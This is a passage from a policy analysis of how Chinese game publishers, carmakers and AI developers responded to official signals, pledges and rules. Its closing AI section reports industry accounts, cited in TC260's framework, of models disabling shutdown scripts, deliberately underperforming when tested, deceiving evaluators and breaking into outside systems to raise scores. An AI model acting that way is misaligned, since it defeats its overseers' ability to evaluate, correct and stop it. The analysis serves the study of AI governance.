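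The freeze on licences probably influenced publishers more than any document did, because a publisher that obeyed the limits on children lost a few per cent of its sales, while one that couldn't get licences had nothing new to sell. Publishers also had reason to fix everything officials had ever complained about, because nobody had told them what would satisfy the regulator. This evidence is circumstantial, since the freeze overlapped with strict written rules on children. Refusing approvals also goes beyond signalling, even when officials say nothing about it.

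### Three hours a week

In November 2019 the NPPA limited players under 18 to an hour and a half of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Companies had to enforce the limits by finding out players' ages and shutting children out.

In early August 2021, a state-run newspaper likened online games to opium (Letzing, 2021). Tencent, the largest publisher, then cut its playing limits for minors to one hour on ordinary days and two on holidays, and barred children under 12 from spending money in its games (Above the Law, 2021). The article was enough to prompt these changes, which no law required, at a time when the state was punishing other technology companies and had just stopped issuing game licences.

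It didn't satisfy officials. On 30 August the NPPA announced that, from September, children could play online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays, or three hours in a normal week. Malay Mail (2021) reports that scores of game makers, including Tencent, promised in September to police their content and enforce the limits.

Companies check ages through real-name registration, and the game closes when a child's time runs out. Tencent also used face recognition to look for children playing on adult accounts. Companies have since added tools for parents. NetEase, the second-largest publisher, lets parents manage playing hours across several apps. In 2025 Tencent let parents set a temporary time limit on their own accounts or send a face check to whoever is playing, according to *游戏防沉迷进入“家庭攻坚”阶段* (2025), an article in the state-run magazine *Banyuetan*.

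Tencent reported that children accounted for 6.4% of the time spent on its domestic games in September 2020 and 0.7% in September 2021. Their share of receipts fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, according to GamesIndustry.biz. Tencent said that by July 2022 children's playing time was 92% lower than a year earlier, and described itself as "fully compliant".

These figures count only the children Tencent can identify. A boy who plays on his grandmother's account adds to adult playing time, so successful evasion makes the company's results look better. Tencent says it upgraded its screening for misused accounts, but outsiders can't check how many it misses.

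Parents often help children get around the limits. In the games industry's 2025 survey, about 45% of parents said they would use their own identity card to register an account for their child, and another 26% knew that their child had secretly used a relative's card or account. Among children who played for more than three hours a week, over 70% had used the account or identity of a parent or older relative. Companies could do everything the rule required and still fail to stop a child whose parent completed the face scan.

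### Seven billion hours of play

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023) is the largest independent test of the limits. It examined the 2019 rule using anonymous records from Unity Technologies, whose software many developers use to build games and track play. The records covered 7.04 billion hours of play in China, on more than a million games, from 11 weeks before the limits took effect on 1 November 2019 to 11 weeks after. They contained almost 2.5 billion player profiles, more than China's population, so many people must have had more than one.

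The researchers counted a profile as a heavy player in any week when it was used for more than four hours a day on six days. An average of 0.77% of profiles met that definition before the limits and 0.88% did afterwards, a 14% rise in the odds of heavy play. The researchers had decided in advance to ignore any change smaller than a doubling, so they didn't treat the rise as a sign that the rule had backfired. Belgium, Russia and Sweden, which had no such rule, saw larger rises over the same weeks.

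Other ways of analysing the data gave similar answers. Average playing time rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. Among 10,000 profiles that played in all 22 weeks, heavy play became somewhat more likely once the limits began. Chinese players' habits didn't change significantly compared with those of players elsewhere in East Asia. New installations didn't rise either, as they might have if children had been opening extra accounts. After reviewers asked about the stricter 2021 rule, the researchers compared the 11 weeks before it with the 11 weeks after and found that heavy play had risen from 0.44% to 0.59%.

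Unity's records don't include players' ages. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that children may have played less while adults played more, but they still think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation. The data don't justify that conclusion. Children accounted for 6.4% of the time spent on Tencent's games in 2020. If they made up the same share of heavy players and all of them had stopped, heavy play would have fallen from 0.77% to about 0.72%. A fall that small would not have counted as meaningful in the study, and heavy play often changed by more than that from one week to another. The study could therefore have found no fall even if every child in China had obeyed the limits.

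The data also come mostly from smaller developers. Tencent can afford face recognition and is an obvious target for regulators, whereas a three-person studio may be unable to check ages and have little fear of inspection. Zendle and colleagues suggest that smaller companies may have complied less, and that some children may have moved to their games. Their findings are therefore compatible with large falls at Tencent, whose results may not be typical of the industry.

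### What children did after 2021

The industry's own surveys are more positive. In November 2022 a government-run industry committee declared that gaming addiction among minors had been "basically resolved" because more than 75% of young players played for less than three hours a week, according to *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (The China Project, 2022). The announcement raised hopes of looser regulation, as Feng's *Chinese industry body declares initial victory in reducing video game addiction* notes, so the committee had an interest in reporting success.

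The share it reports has also risen little, from about 68% in 2021, a year that included four months of the new rule, to 71% in 2025. By the industry's own count, then, more than a quarter of young players exceed the legal maximum.

Most academic surveys found that children played less. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, surveyed 430 children who had played for at least two hours a day before the 2021 rule. Three months after it began, about 85% said they had complied, 14% admitted using a relative's identity and 3% admitted renting an account. The children received the questionnaire through their teachers, so they may have underreported violations.

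*Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time* (2024), a commentary on this study, objected that it hadn't mentioned the 2019 limits. Those limits already banned two hours a day of online play on ordinary days, so unless these 430 children were playing offline, they had been getting round the earlier rule before the 2021 one took effect.

Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) replied in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*. They widened the sample to 2,715 children and reported that 93.6% complied. Average play fell from 60 minutes a day to just under 44, but that is still about five hours a week, well over the limit. The researchers say some of this may have been offline play, which the rule doesn't cover.

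Two smaller studies are harder to interpret. In *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) followed 459 rural adolescents and found that weekly play fell over the following year, from 3.5 hours to 2.6 among those with high scores for smartphone addiction. The study had no comparison group, and children chosen for unusually high scores tend to move back towards the average anyway. In *Potential effects of a gaming restriction policy*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 546 teenagers used the internet less in term time than in the summer holidays, and more again in the winter break, but school could explain that pattern.

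*Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the 2021 rule reduced play. Wang used a nationally representative survey and a difference-in-differences design, which compares how behaviour changed among people a policy affected with how it changed among similar people it didn't. Minors' gaming fell sharply, with what Wang calls "substantial but incomplete compliance". In an earlier working paper version, Wang estimated that total internet use fell by 56 minutes a day.

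So the rule probably did reduce playing time, at least for a while, though it did not limit every child. In 2026 Xinhua's *China moves to create phone-free classrooms, help minors navigate digital age* described a 10-year-old in Chongqing who had spent nearly eight hours a day on screens that summer, paid for items in online games and kept cracking the password on his mother's tablet.

### Obeying the rule and solving the problem

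The government limited gaming to make children healthier and get them to study more. Wang found no measurable effect on study effort, grades or health. Some of the freed time went to other screens. In Zhou and colleagues' survey of heavy players, 59% said they watched short videos when they couldn't play, and 20% watched other people play games live. Some did what officials had hoped, with 41% saying they studied and 36% that they played sport. In Wang's *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, which uses mobile app data, users spent more time on social media and e-books after the rule and less on education apps.

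The rules made it easy for minors to switch from games to other apps. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, restricted only users under 14, while the game limits applied up to 18, according to the Cato Institute's *Video Games*. In September 2026 the internet regulator, the CAC, published a draft that would cover more of these substitutes. Under it, children under 16 could use social networks, and AI services that may affect their thinking, only in a "minor mode", according to Xinhua's *China drafts guidelines to strengthen online protection for minors* (2026).

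A company can therefore comply fully while the policy fails. This is different from symbolic compliance, because Tencent spent money on real checks and lost customers. It did what officials had asked, which was to control the hours that registered minors spent in its games, something it could measure. Nobody had asked it to make children study, and it couldn't have. A regulator can therefore truthfully announce that firms have obeyed without revealing much about the original problem.

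### The spending rules that went away

By late 2023 regulators were issuing licences regularly again and investors had started to relax. On Friday 22 December the NPPA published draft rules on spending in games. Publishers would have to cap how much any player, adult or child, could put into an account, and show pop-up warnings about "irrational consumption behaviour", according to Caixin's *China Drafts Rules to Tighten Limits on Monetization for Online Games* (2023). The rules would also bar them from rewarding players for logging in every day, spending for the first time or spending several times in a row, all of which was standard practice in the industry.

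Tencent's shares fell by as much as 16% that day and NetEase's by as much as 25%, according to Business Today (2023). At one point the falls had erased almost $80 billion in market value. A Hong Kong broker told Business Today that the problem was less the rule itself than the risk of further surprises, a risk people had thought was over.

*Tencent Says China's New Rule Has No Fundamental Changes* (Li, 2023) reports that a vice-president of Tencent's games business said the draft didn't fundamentally change the industry's business model. He was trying to reassure investors, so the remark is weak evidence of what the company planned. Still, Tencent said little would change after a formal draft from its own regulator with detailed prohibitions, although in August 2021 a newspaper article had led it to tighten its limits before the law changed. The main difference was probably what Tencent expected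 to follow. In 2021 it was in the middle of a crackdown, and by December 2023 the government was trying to revive the economy.

Officials soon retreated. A day after publishing the draft, the NPPA said it would "carefully study" the public's views. On 25 December, just after the share slump, it approved 105 games, including some from Tencent and NetEase (Fortune, 2023). The regulator was reassuring publishers with the same licences that had frightened them in 2021. Both companies' shares recovered part of their losses on 27 December (Lim, 2023, *Shares of Tencent and NetEase bounce back*).

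On 3 January 2024 Reuters reported that Feng Shixin, the head of the propaganda department's publishing unit, had lost his job in the days after the draft appeared. The report relied on five anonymous sources (Fortune, 2024). Officials didn't publicly connect his departure to the draft. The comment period ended on 22 January, and the draft then reportedly disappeared from the NPPA's website.

Publishers could conclude that a draft may represent only the department that wrote it, and that a draft may be dropped if it hurts share prices badly enough. The NPPA had also given them reason to doubt that a crackdown would follow its next warning. The official's reported removal gave other regulators a reason to hesitate before issuing another strict draft, since he apparently suffered more for acting than any publisher did for waiting.

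But the retreat didn't fully restore confidence. Bloomberg (2024) reports that shares in Tencent and its rivals barely responded to the news about Feng. Investors had learned that officials could reverse course in either direction within a week.

Sales recovered more than trust did. Chinese players spent a record 350.8 billion yuan on games in 2025, which China Securities Journal's *万亿元级“游戏经济”生态浮现* (2025) credits to supportive policy and plentiful licences. A publisher that started removing its daily rewards on 22 December 2023 would have given up income for a rule that its competitors never had to follow.

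## Did carmakers change their prices and safety claims when told to?

Just as game publishers need official approval for each new game, carmakers need the industry ministry (MIIT) to list each new model before anyone can sell it in China. But the listing covers the car's design, not its price, so officials who wanted carmakers to stop cutting prices had to rely mostly on requests. In 2025 they also asked carmakers to stop exaggerating what their driver-assistance software could do. Carmakers changed their advertising within weeks, but officials were still asking them to stop cutting prices in October 2026.

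### The pledge that lost its price clause

Tesla started cutting prices in China in late 2022, and other big brands followed as sales slowed. On 6 July 2023, 16 carmakers including Tesla, BYD, Nio and Geely signed four commitments, one of which was to avoid "abnormal pricing". The China Association of Automobile Manufacturers (CAAM) organised the signing and an MIIT official witnessed it (Zhang and Goh, 2023, *China's auto group retracts pledge to avoid 'abnormal pricing'*), so the commitments had some official weight but were not an order.

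Bloomberg's *Pledge against ‘abnormal pricing practices’ retracted two days after being announced* (2023) reports that CAAM deleted the pricing clause two days later because it conflicted with China's antitrust law. Tesla had announced a new incentive for buyers the day before the deletion. This is weak evidence of defection, because the incentive was part of a global referral scheme that Tesla had probably planned earlier.

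The August cuts are better evidence. Tesla cut the price of two Model Y versions by 14,000 yuan, and Leapmotor and Geely's Zeekr brand cut prices too. Tesla's sales in China had fallen 31% between June and July while BYD's had risen 3% (Gordon, 2023, *Tesla restarting its price war in China with new cuts*). As in the food-delivery war, a company losing ground had little reason to keep to a truce.

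The pledge is a poor test of signalling because its pricing clause lasted only two days. Antitrust law still barred rivals from agreeing on prices afterwards, so officials couldn't ask carmakers to set a minimum price together. They could only ask each carmaker to be "rational", which each could interpret in its own favour. The same law bars competitors from agreeing to hold back new technology or products, so AI labs might need an exemption to make a pact to slow down.

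### BYD's discounts

On 23 May 2025 BYD, China's best-selling car brand, announced discounts of up to 34%. They covered 22 electric and plug-in hybrid models until the end of June (Fortune, 2025). Several competitors followed. Within about a week the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers accused "a certain automaker" of setting off a price-war panic (Taipei Times, 2025), and an unnamed official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said that price wars "produce no winners and no future".

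In early June MIIT, the market regulator (SAMR) and the state planner (NDRC) called in executives from more than a dozen carmakers, including BYD, Geely and Xiaomi. Officials told them to "self-regulate" and not to sell below cost or offer unreasonable discounts. They also complained about "zero-mileage" cars. These are new cars that carmakers count as sold after passing them to dealers or finance companies, and that then turn up on the second-hand market. The meeting produced no binding order, and Lew (2025), in *China warns BYD, rivals to self-regulate on price war woes*, reports that it was unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the officials' instructions.

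Cui Dongshu, who heads the China Passenger Car Association, counts the models whose makers cut their prices. The business news site 每经网 gives his figures for 2025 and for the first five months of 2026, each with the change from a year earlier. We can use these to calculate how many models a month had price cuts before and after the June meeting.

| Period | All models per month | Battery-electric | Petrol and diesel |
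| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 18.3 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Jan–May 2025 | 16.2 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Jun–Dec 2025 | 13.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Jan–May 2026 | 15.4 | 4.4 | 6.4 |

Fewer battery-electric models had price cuts after the meeting, and the number kept falling in 2026. Over the same period, cuts on petrol and diesel cars became more common, so the overall rate of cuts in early 2026 was only slightly below its level before the meeting. Officials had directed most of their complaints at electric-car makers, so their signal may have worked on the cars it targeted. Electric-car makers may also have had less room to cut prices because their materials were getting more expensive.

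每经网 also mentions a looser tally of more than 100 models with price cuts by May 2025, against 81 in Cui's data, and neither count measures the size of the cuts. Only six models had price cuts in February 2026, but the new-energy cars among them (battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids) became 48,000 yuan cheaper on average, or 13.5%, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). Carmakers can also discount without changing their list prices, by offering cheap loans, free insurance or money to dealers. Gasgoo's *November Auto Market Retail Sales Fall 25%, Tesla First to Extend Incentives* (2026) reports that Tesla extended its incentives to the end of December in November 2026, when retail sales were heading for a 25% fall.

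### From requests towards rules

The rebukes to BYD were part of a wider campaign against "involution", a Chinese term for competition that exhausts everyone and gets nobody ahead. The Politburo warned companies against it in July 2024. In July 2025 the NDRC and SAMR proposed changes to the Price Law that would more clearly define unfair pricing, including selling below cost.

Officials then became more specific. In January 2026 the NDRC, MIIT and SAMR told 17 carmakers to resist disorderly price wars (DealStreetAsia's *Chinese regulators urge automakers to resist price wars in EV sector*), and said they would investigate costs and monitor prices. In February SAMR issued pricing guidelines for the industry that covered price labels and promotions, among other things. Great Wall Motor and Xiaomi soon declared their support, according to the Internet Info Agency.

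On 11 June 2026 MIIT and SAMR summoned carmakers they suspected of "irrational competition". Xinhua's report cites the Price Law, the rules against dumping and the new guidelines, but names no company and announces no penalty. 每经网 asked two leading carmakers the next day, and both denied being there. An executive at one of them said it couldn't have been summoned because it hadn't fought a price war. Rivals therefore couldn't tell which companies were supposed to change, and those companies avoided public embarrassment.

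On 15 October, officials from four departments met more than 30 carmakers and again urged them to resist irrational competition (Xinhua's *China urges automakers to resist irrational competition, ensure product safety* (2026)). The officials probably would not have repeated the request if the earlier ones had worked.

### Profits kept falling

Officials wanted carmakers to make money, but the industry became less profitable. Its profit margin was 4.3% in 2024, 4.1% in 2025 and 3.3% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China’s Auto Industry Amid Price Wars*. In September 2026 the margin was 1.4%, the lowest for any month on record, and profits were 14.2 billion yuan, 68% less than a year earlier. An (2026) reports in *China Auto Industry Profits Plunge 68%* that third-quarter profit at the state-owned carmaker SAIC fell by 76.7% and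 that Changan made a loss. Chery did better in the first nine months of 2026, when exports made up 70% of its group's sales.

Margins are an unreliable guide to discounting, though. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue per vehicle rose by 5.8% to about 344,000 yuan, while costs per vehicle rose by 7%. The revenue figure covers the whole supply chain and exports, so it isn't the showroom price. Cui blames the squeeze on margins on price wars, which stop carmakers from passing on higher costs, but he also mentions weak demand and more expensive metals, oil and chips.

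Some observers think the signals are working. Shu (2026), in *China's auto supply chain shifts from price wars to value competition*, writes that the price war is cooling as regulators tighten oversight, and that carmakers are having to compete on technology and service. Eight days earlier, Gasgoo's *"Golden September, Silver Ten" Vanishes* (2026) asked how long the price war could last, after retail sales fell 24% in the first 11 days of October. Low profits may also be restraining carmakers. In July, CAAM put the net earnings on a 100,000-yuan car at only 1,500 yuan, which led Ren (2026), in *Rising raw material costs hit Chinese carmakers’ profit margins, price war plans*, to expect fewer new cuts. The campaign has probably contributed to the fall in electric-car discounts, but it is hard to say how much.

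### The promise to pay suppliers

Carmakers had been funding some of their discounts by delaying payments to suppliers. Net margins at parts makers fell from 9% in 2015 to 3.8% in early 2025, according to Mizuho Bank (2025). In June 2025, 17 carmakers promised to pay suppliers within 60 days.

The request for payment within 60 days was much better than "be rational" because it contained a number. The carmakers' pledge also followed the State Council's revision of its regulation on payments to small and medium-sized firms, which took effect on 1 June 2025 (Li, 2026, *Carmakers deliver on 60-day payment pledge, finds CAAM*). The carmakers were therefore partly promising to do what the state already required.

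In February 2026 CAAM announced that the 17 companies now took 54 days on average to pay suppliers, about 10 fewer than a year earlier (Caixin Global's *China Carmakers Speed Supplier Payments Under ‘Anti-Involution’ Push* (2026)). Payment times in company accounts also fell, but they were much longer. According to Internet Info Agency data, carmakers listed in mainland China took 103 days to pay at the end of 2025, down from 115 in the middle of the year. Those listed in Hong Kong took 180, down from 212.

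The improvement then seems to have reversed. In the first half of 2026, the average payment time at 14 large listed carmakers was about 187 days, 23 days longer than at the end of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China Pushes Automakers to Pay SME Suppliers Within 60 Days*. Falling sales may explain part of the rise, since the measure compares unpaid bills with the cost of recent production.

A company's payment time can be 54 days by one count and 187 by another, mostly because the counts start and end at different points. Suppose a supplier delivers parts on 1 January and the carmaker formally accepts them on 1 March. On 25 April the carmaker hands over a bank acceptance bill, which is a bank's promise to pay in six months. The carmaker can report that it paid in 55 days, although the supplier must wait almost ten months after delivery for cash or sell the bill early at a discount. China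 Daily reports that an official at the dealers' association had warned about this in June 2025 and wanted the government to require cash and ban six-month bills.

The government partly took that advice 15 months later, in September 2026, when MIIT and SAMR issued rules to close the loopholes in the pledge (Reuters' *China issues stricter supplier payment rules for automakers*). Carmakers must now inspect ordinary parts within three working days and report on their payments twice a year, and they may not force suppliers to accept bills instead of cash. An MIIT official said that the 2025 pledge had shortened payment times but that large differences remained between carmakers and even between subsidiaries of one company (Caixin Global's *China Tightens Rules to Speed Automakers’ Payments to Suppliers* (2026)).

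In November MIIT asked CAAM to assess the 17 carmakers every year, with random checks on suppliers, according to Yicai Global's *CAAM to Scrutinize Supplier Payment Practices at Major Chinese Carmakers*. CAAM is supposed to be an independent third party, but it is the carmakers' own association, so the checks on suppliers matter more than the companies' reports. However, a supplier that depends on BYD for orders may not want to complain.

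The pledge probably got the 17 firms to pay somewhat faster for a while. But it took a binding regulation to prompt the pledge and a second set of rules to define what the carmakers had promised.

### Why carmakers kept undercutting each other

China's car factories used only 49.5% of their capacity in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *BYD unleashes an EV industry reckoning that alarms Beijing* (2025). A carmaker has to pay for its buildings, machines and debts however few cars it makes, so even a very cheap sale is attractive. In an invented example, a 100,000-yuan car needs 85,000 yuan of parts and labour, and its share of the factory's fixed costs is 13,500 yuan, which leaves a profit of 1,500 yuan, as in CAAM's figure. If the carmaker cuts the price to 90,000 yuan, it loses 8,500 yuan a car on paper, but each extra sale still brings in 5,000 yuan towards fixed costs it would have to pay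 anyway.

The example also shows why it is hard to enforce a request not to sell below cost. At 90,000 yuan, the car sells for less than its full cost but more than the cost of making one more. Carmakers and regulators can disagree about which cost to use, and the fixed cost per car depends on how many cars the company expects to sell.

A carmaker that doesn't match price cuts can also lose customers for good. A consultant at AlixPartners told Bloomberg that a company that doesn't follow a leader's cut may lose its "chance to stay at the table". Another analyst thought BYD wanted the others to give up. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the two-firm game, except that the biggest company might gain even from a price war that everyone joins, if it can outlast its rivals.

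Overcapacity would shrink if weak carmakers closed, but local governments often prevent that. Some own carmakers, including SAIC in Shanghai and GAC in Guangzhou. Others invest in them, as Hefei did in 2020 when it led a 7 billion yuan rescue of the electric-car maker Nio. Local officials get credit for the jobs, tax revenue and parts suppliers that a car plant brings. If the plant loses money, the city can help with cheap land, loans or orders for taxis and government cars. In 2024, 16 electric and hybrid brands left the market, but 13 new ones launched.

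A city that lets its carmaker fail loses the jobs, while surviving companies elsewhere get the customers. Each city therefore has good reason to protect its carmaker, and the country ends up with more factories than it needs. Xi complained about this in July 2025, when he asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. But Beijing hasn't been consistent. In September 2025 the central government set a target of about 32.3 million vehicle sales for the year, roughly 3% more than in 2024, which a carmaker could have quoted to justify a discount.

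### The Xiaomi crash and the advertisements

By early 2025 many Chinese carmakers were selling "smart driving" systems. Most were Level 2, meaning the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must watch the road at all times. In February BYD said it would fit its own system, God's Eye, across most of its range, including cars that cost less than 70,000 yuan.

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. Xiaomi said the car was travelling at 116 km/h with its driver-assistance system on as it approached roadworks. The system detected an obstacle and warned the driver, who took over. Within seconds the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h.

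On 16 April MIIT called in nearly 60 representatives of major carmakers. In its public statement, it told them to test their systems thoroughly, explain the systems' limits and avoid exaggerated or false advertising. According to more specific notes of the meeting that circulated in the industry, MIIT also told them not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving", to call their products "combined driver assistance" and give the level, and to stop using customers to test unfinished features.

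The Shanghai motor show opened a week later, and carmakers that had planned to promote smart driving talked about safety instead. Xiaomi soon replaced "smart driving" with "assisted driving" in its descriptions of the SU7. Nobody had issued a new rule on the wording, so this is one of the clearest examples in any of the industries of a signal working.

Carmakers had other reasons to comply besides the signal. Chinese law already prohibited false advertising, the ministry that made the request also approves every new car model, and three deaths had made the subject risky for any company to boast about. A carmaker also gave up little by changing a label when its rivals had to change theirs too.

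The success was only partial. BYD kept the name God's Eye. In August 2025 SAMR and MIIT published a draft notice against names and advertising that could make drivers think a car drives itself, and in September six departments started a three-month campaign against online misconduct in the car industry, including exaggerated claims. Officials would have had less reason to do either if every company had stopped making such claims in April. Giving a system a more honest name also doesn't improve its ability to detect obstacles such as concrete barriers.

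### Software, testing and design

In July 2025 Dongchedi, a Chinese car-reviewing site, tested driver-assistance systems in 36 cars on a closed stretch of highway, with hazards that included roadworks. None of the cars handled every situation. Carmakers and owners argued about whether the tests were fair. The ministry had asked for thorough testing only three months earlier, which is too little time to redesign a system, so the results don't prove that the companies ignored the request.

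Officials had stronger tools for this part of the job. Carmakers can change how a car drives by sending it new software. In February 2025, a month before the crash, a notice from MIIT and SAMR tightened control of these updates. Carmakers have to file them with the authorities, and need approval before an update adds automated driving or changes the safety characteristics that officials approved.

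In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s for a software update because their highway assistance might not recognise or respond properly to some unusual situations. The update might have helped in the March crash, but it came almost six months later, through the legal recall process, whereas the new wording took a few weeks.

That same month MIIT published a draft mandatory national standard for combined driver assistance, planned to take effect in 2027. The draft would require systems to monitor whether drivers are paying attention and to pass tests on tracks and roads. A carmaker that failed the tests couldn't get a new model approved. Officials have also set a mandatory standard for door handles, because handles that lie flush with the door can be hard to open after a crash. That standard, published in February 2026, will ban fully hidden handles on new models from January 2027. Models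 already approved have until 2029.

Product approval has also held back more advanced systems. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver can look away until the car signals them to take over. Several carmakers said in 2025 that they were ready to sell Level 3 cars, but they had to wait for MIIT's permission. MIIT approved the first two models in December 2025, for low or moderate speeds on particular roads in Chongqing and Beijing.

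Basic testing remained a problem. In 2026 Dongchedi released a video showing the brake-pedal brackets of three Maextro V800s, luxury vehicles that the carmaker JAC makes with Huawei, breaking during repeated emergency stops from 100 km/h. MIIT intervened. At the October meeting the four departments asked carmakers to manage innovative designs more carefully and to improve testing and validation, much as MIIT had 18 months earlier.

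### How the requests compare

Officials made these four requests to many of the same companies, at nearly the same time and often through the same ministry. This makes them easier to compare than requests to different industries.

| Condition | Discounts | Supplier payments | Advertising | Design and testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible conduct | List prices yes, hidden incentives no | Partly, through accounts | Yes | Mostly hidden until something fails |
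| Clear request | No, "irrational" had no definition | 60 days, but no agreed starting point until 2026 | Yes, particular words | Vague until the draft standard |
| Chokepoint | None that officials used | None that officials used | Product approval, in the background | Product approval and recalls |
| Cheap compliance | No | No | Yes | No |
| Few firms | Dozens | 17 that pledged | Dozens | Dozens |
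| No competing priorities | No, sales targets and local jobs | Mostly | Mostly | Partly, Beijing also wants a lead in smart cars |

Carmakers changed their wording quickly while the discounts went on. Unlike the request on discounts, the request on advertising cost little to follow, and anyone could check whether a carmaker had complied. If one had kept calling its system autonomous, rivals and journalists would have noticed the same day. The number of companies can't explain the difference, because both requests went to much the same carmakers.

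In theory, MIIT could also have used its power to approve new models to curb discounting, by refusing approval to the worst discounters. But it would have had to decide which discounts were unreasonable and explain to city governments why their local factories had no new models to sell. Restricting driver-assistance claims was much easier, because city governments were unlikely to defend the word "autonomous" and nobody would lose a job over it.

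## Have AI developers adopted safety standards when asked?

Like carmakers, Chinese AI developers need official approval for some of what they sell. Since August 2023, companies have had to test any chatbot they offer to the public and register it with the internet regulator, the CAC, which focuses mainly on political and other unwanted content. On catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control, officials have mostly used pledges and guidance. The main developers have registered their chatbots. They have also pledged to test for wider risks, but it is much harder to tell whether they do.

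### How registration works

The duty to register comes from the generative AI rules that the CAC and six other bodies issued in 2023. Article 17 covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026), and in practice that includes any general-purpose chatbot. Providers must show that their model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. They apply through the CAC's office in their province, where officials check the paperwork and try out the model before the application goes to Beijing.

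Nobody can measure "core socialist values" directly, so the standards committee TC260 turned the rules into numerical tests. Its requirements of February 2024 told developers to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, ask the model at least 1,000 of them at random, and get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Without the 5% limit, a developer could pass with a model that refused to discuss anything close to politics.

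A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025. It also covers 31 risks, and it applies from the choice of training data to monitoring after launch. The standard is formally voluntary, but voluntary standards can work almost like rules once a regulator uses them to decide who may launch.

Nearly all large companies probably comply, because officials can remove an unregistered app from app stores, as they did with Didi's. Small providers seem to have been less careful. Regulators acted against thousands of AI products in the 2026 campaign, although many may have broken other rules.

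The success of registration is therefore due to licensing rather than signalling. The duty to register also applies only to public services, so a lab can train a model and use it internally without applying to anyone. Zhang and colleagues point out that the existing rules mainly target content and security problems rather than catastrophes. A model could answer questions about Chinese politics exactly as regulators want and still be very good at hacking into power stations.

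### The pledges of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, 17 companies (16 by some accounts), including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments similar to those made in Seoul. The AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed association, organised the commitments. The companies promised to assess the safety of models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. The tests would include red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and checks on whether it does what its developers intend.

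In July 2025, another body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, convened a session where companies signed an updated version, including five that hadn't signed the first. The new text added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues think may refer to catastrophic misuse.

Neither version is binding. Signing was easy, and a large developer that refused would have stood out, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how developers behave. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. If so, it kept its promise, but it didn't publish the results, so outsiders can't tell from its publications whether it ran the tests.

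### Three versions of one framework

TC260 has also published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. It issued the first two versions together with CNCERT, China's computer emergency centre. The framework is non-binding and matches risks from AI with countermeasures.

Version 2.0, from 2025, went further than the first on open-weight models, jobs and weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that it told developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training, and suggested "circuit breakers" for extreme cases where people lose control of a system. Some of the advice was thin. For example, it asked only for stronger assessment to deal with flaws that spread from open models.

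TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives much more prominence to loss of control. In the preface, TC260 describes AI as beginning to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and asks readers to watch whether its speed and direction could exceed what people can foresee and control. TC260 lists gaining access without permission, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions among the risks of today's models. It refers to industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately performed badly when they detected a test, or broke into real outside systems to get a better score.

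These reports are a problem for the pledges of 2024 and 2025 because, as TC260 notes, such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. A developer could run every test it had promised, get reassuring results, and still be wrong about how safe its model is.

The new version calls promoting innovation the first priority and asks regulators to leave room for mistakes in controlled trials. It also counts foreign export controls as a risk to the supply of chips and software. A lab could quote the preface to its investors to justify slowing down, but the principles a page later also give labs a reason not to.

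Sheehan and Singer think the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, even though each version has an official English translation. Their best evidence is that four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and that some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Guidance from TC260 can therefore become a requirement quite quickly. But labelling is close to the CAC's traditional work on content, and political content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, so guidance on loss of control may not become binding as quickly.

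### Who runs the tests

Separately, on 13 July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry, MIIT, invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark, a shared set of tests for comparing models, and gave them until the next day to apply. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The centre planned to combine automated stress tests with human checks, partly to reduce made-up answers and attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

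The six dimensions don't include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, though "value alignment" could include some tests of loss of control. The benchmark is also meant to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's registration requirements, so the centre may be reusing that list. Companies that take part will help write the tests for their own models, which should make the tests more practical but may also make them easier to pass.

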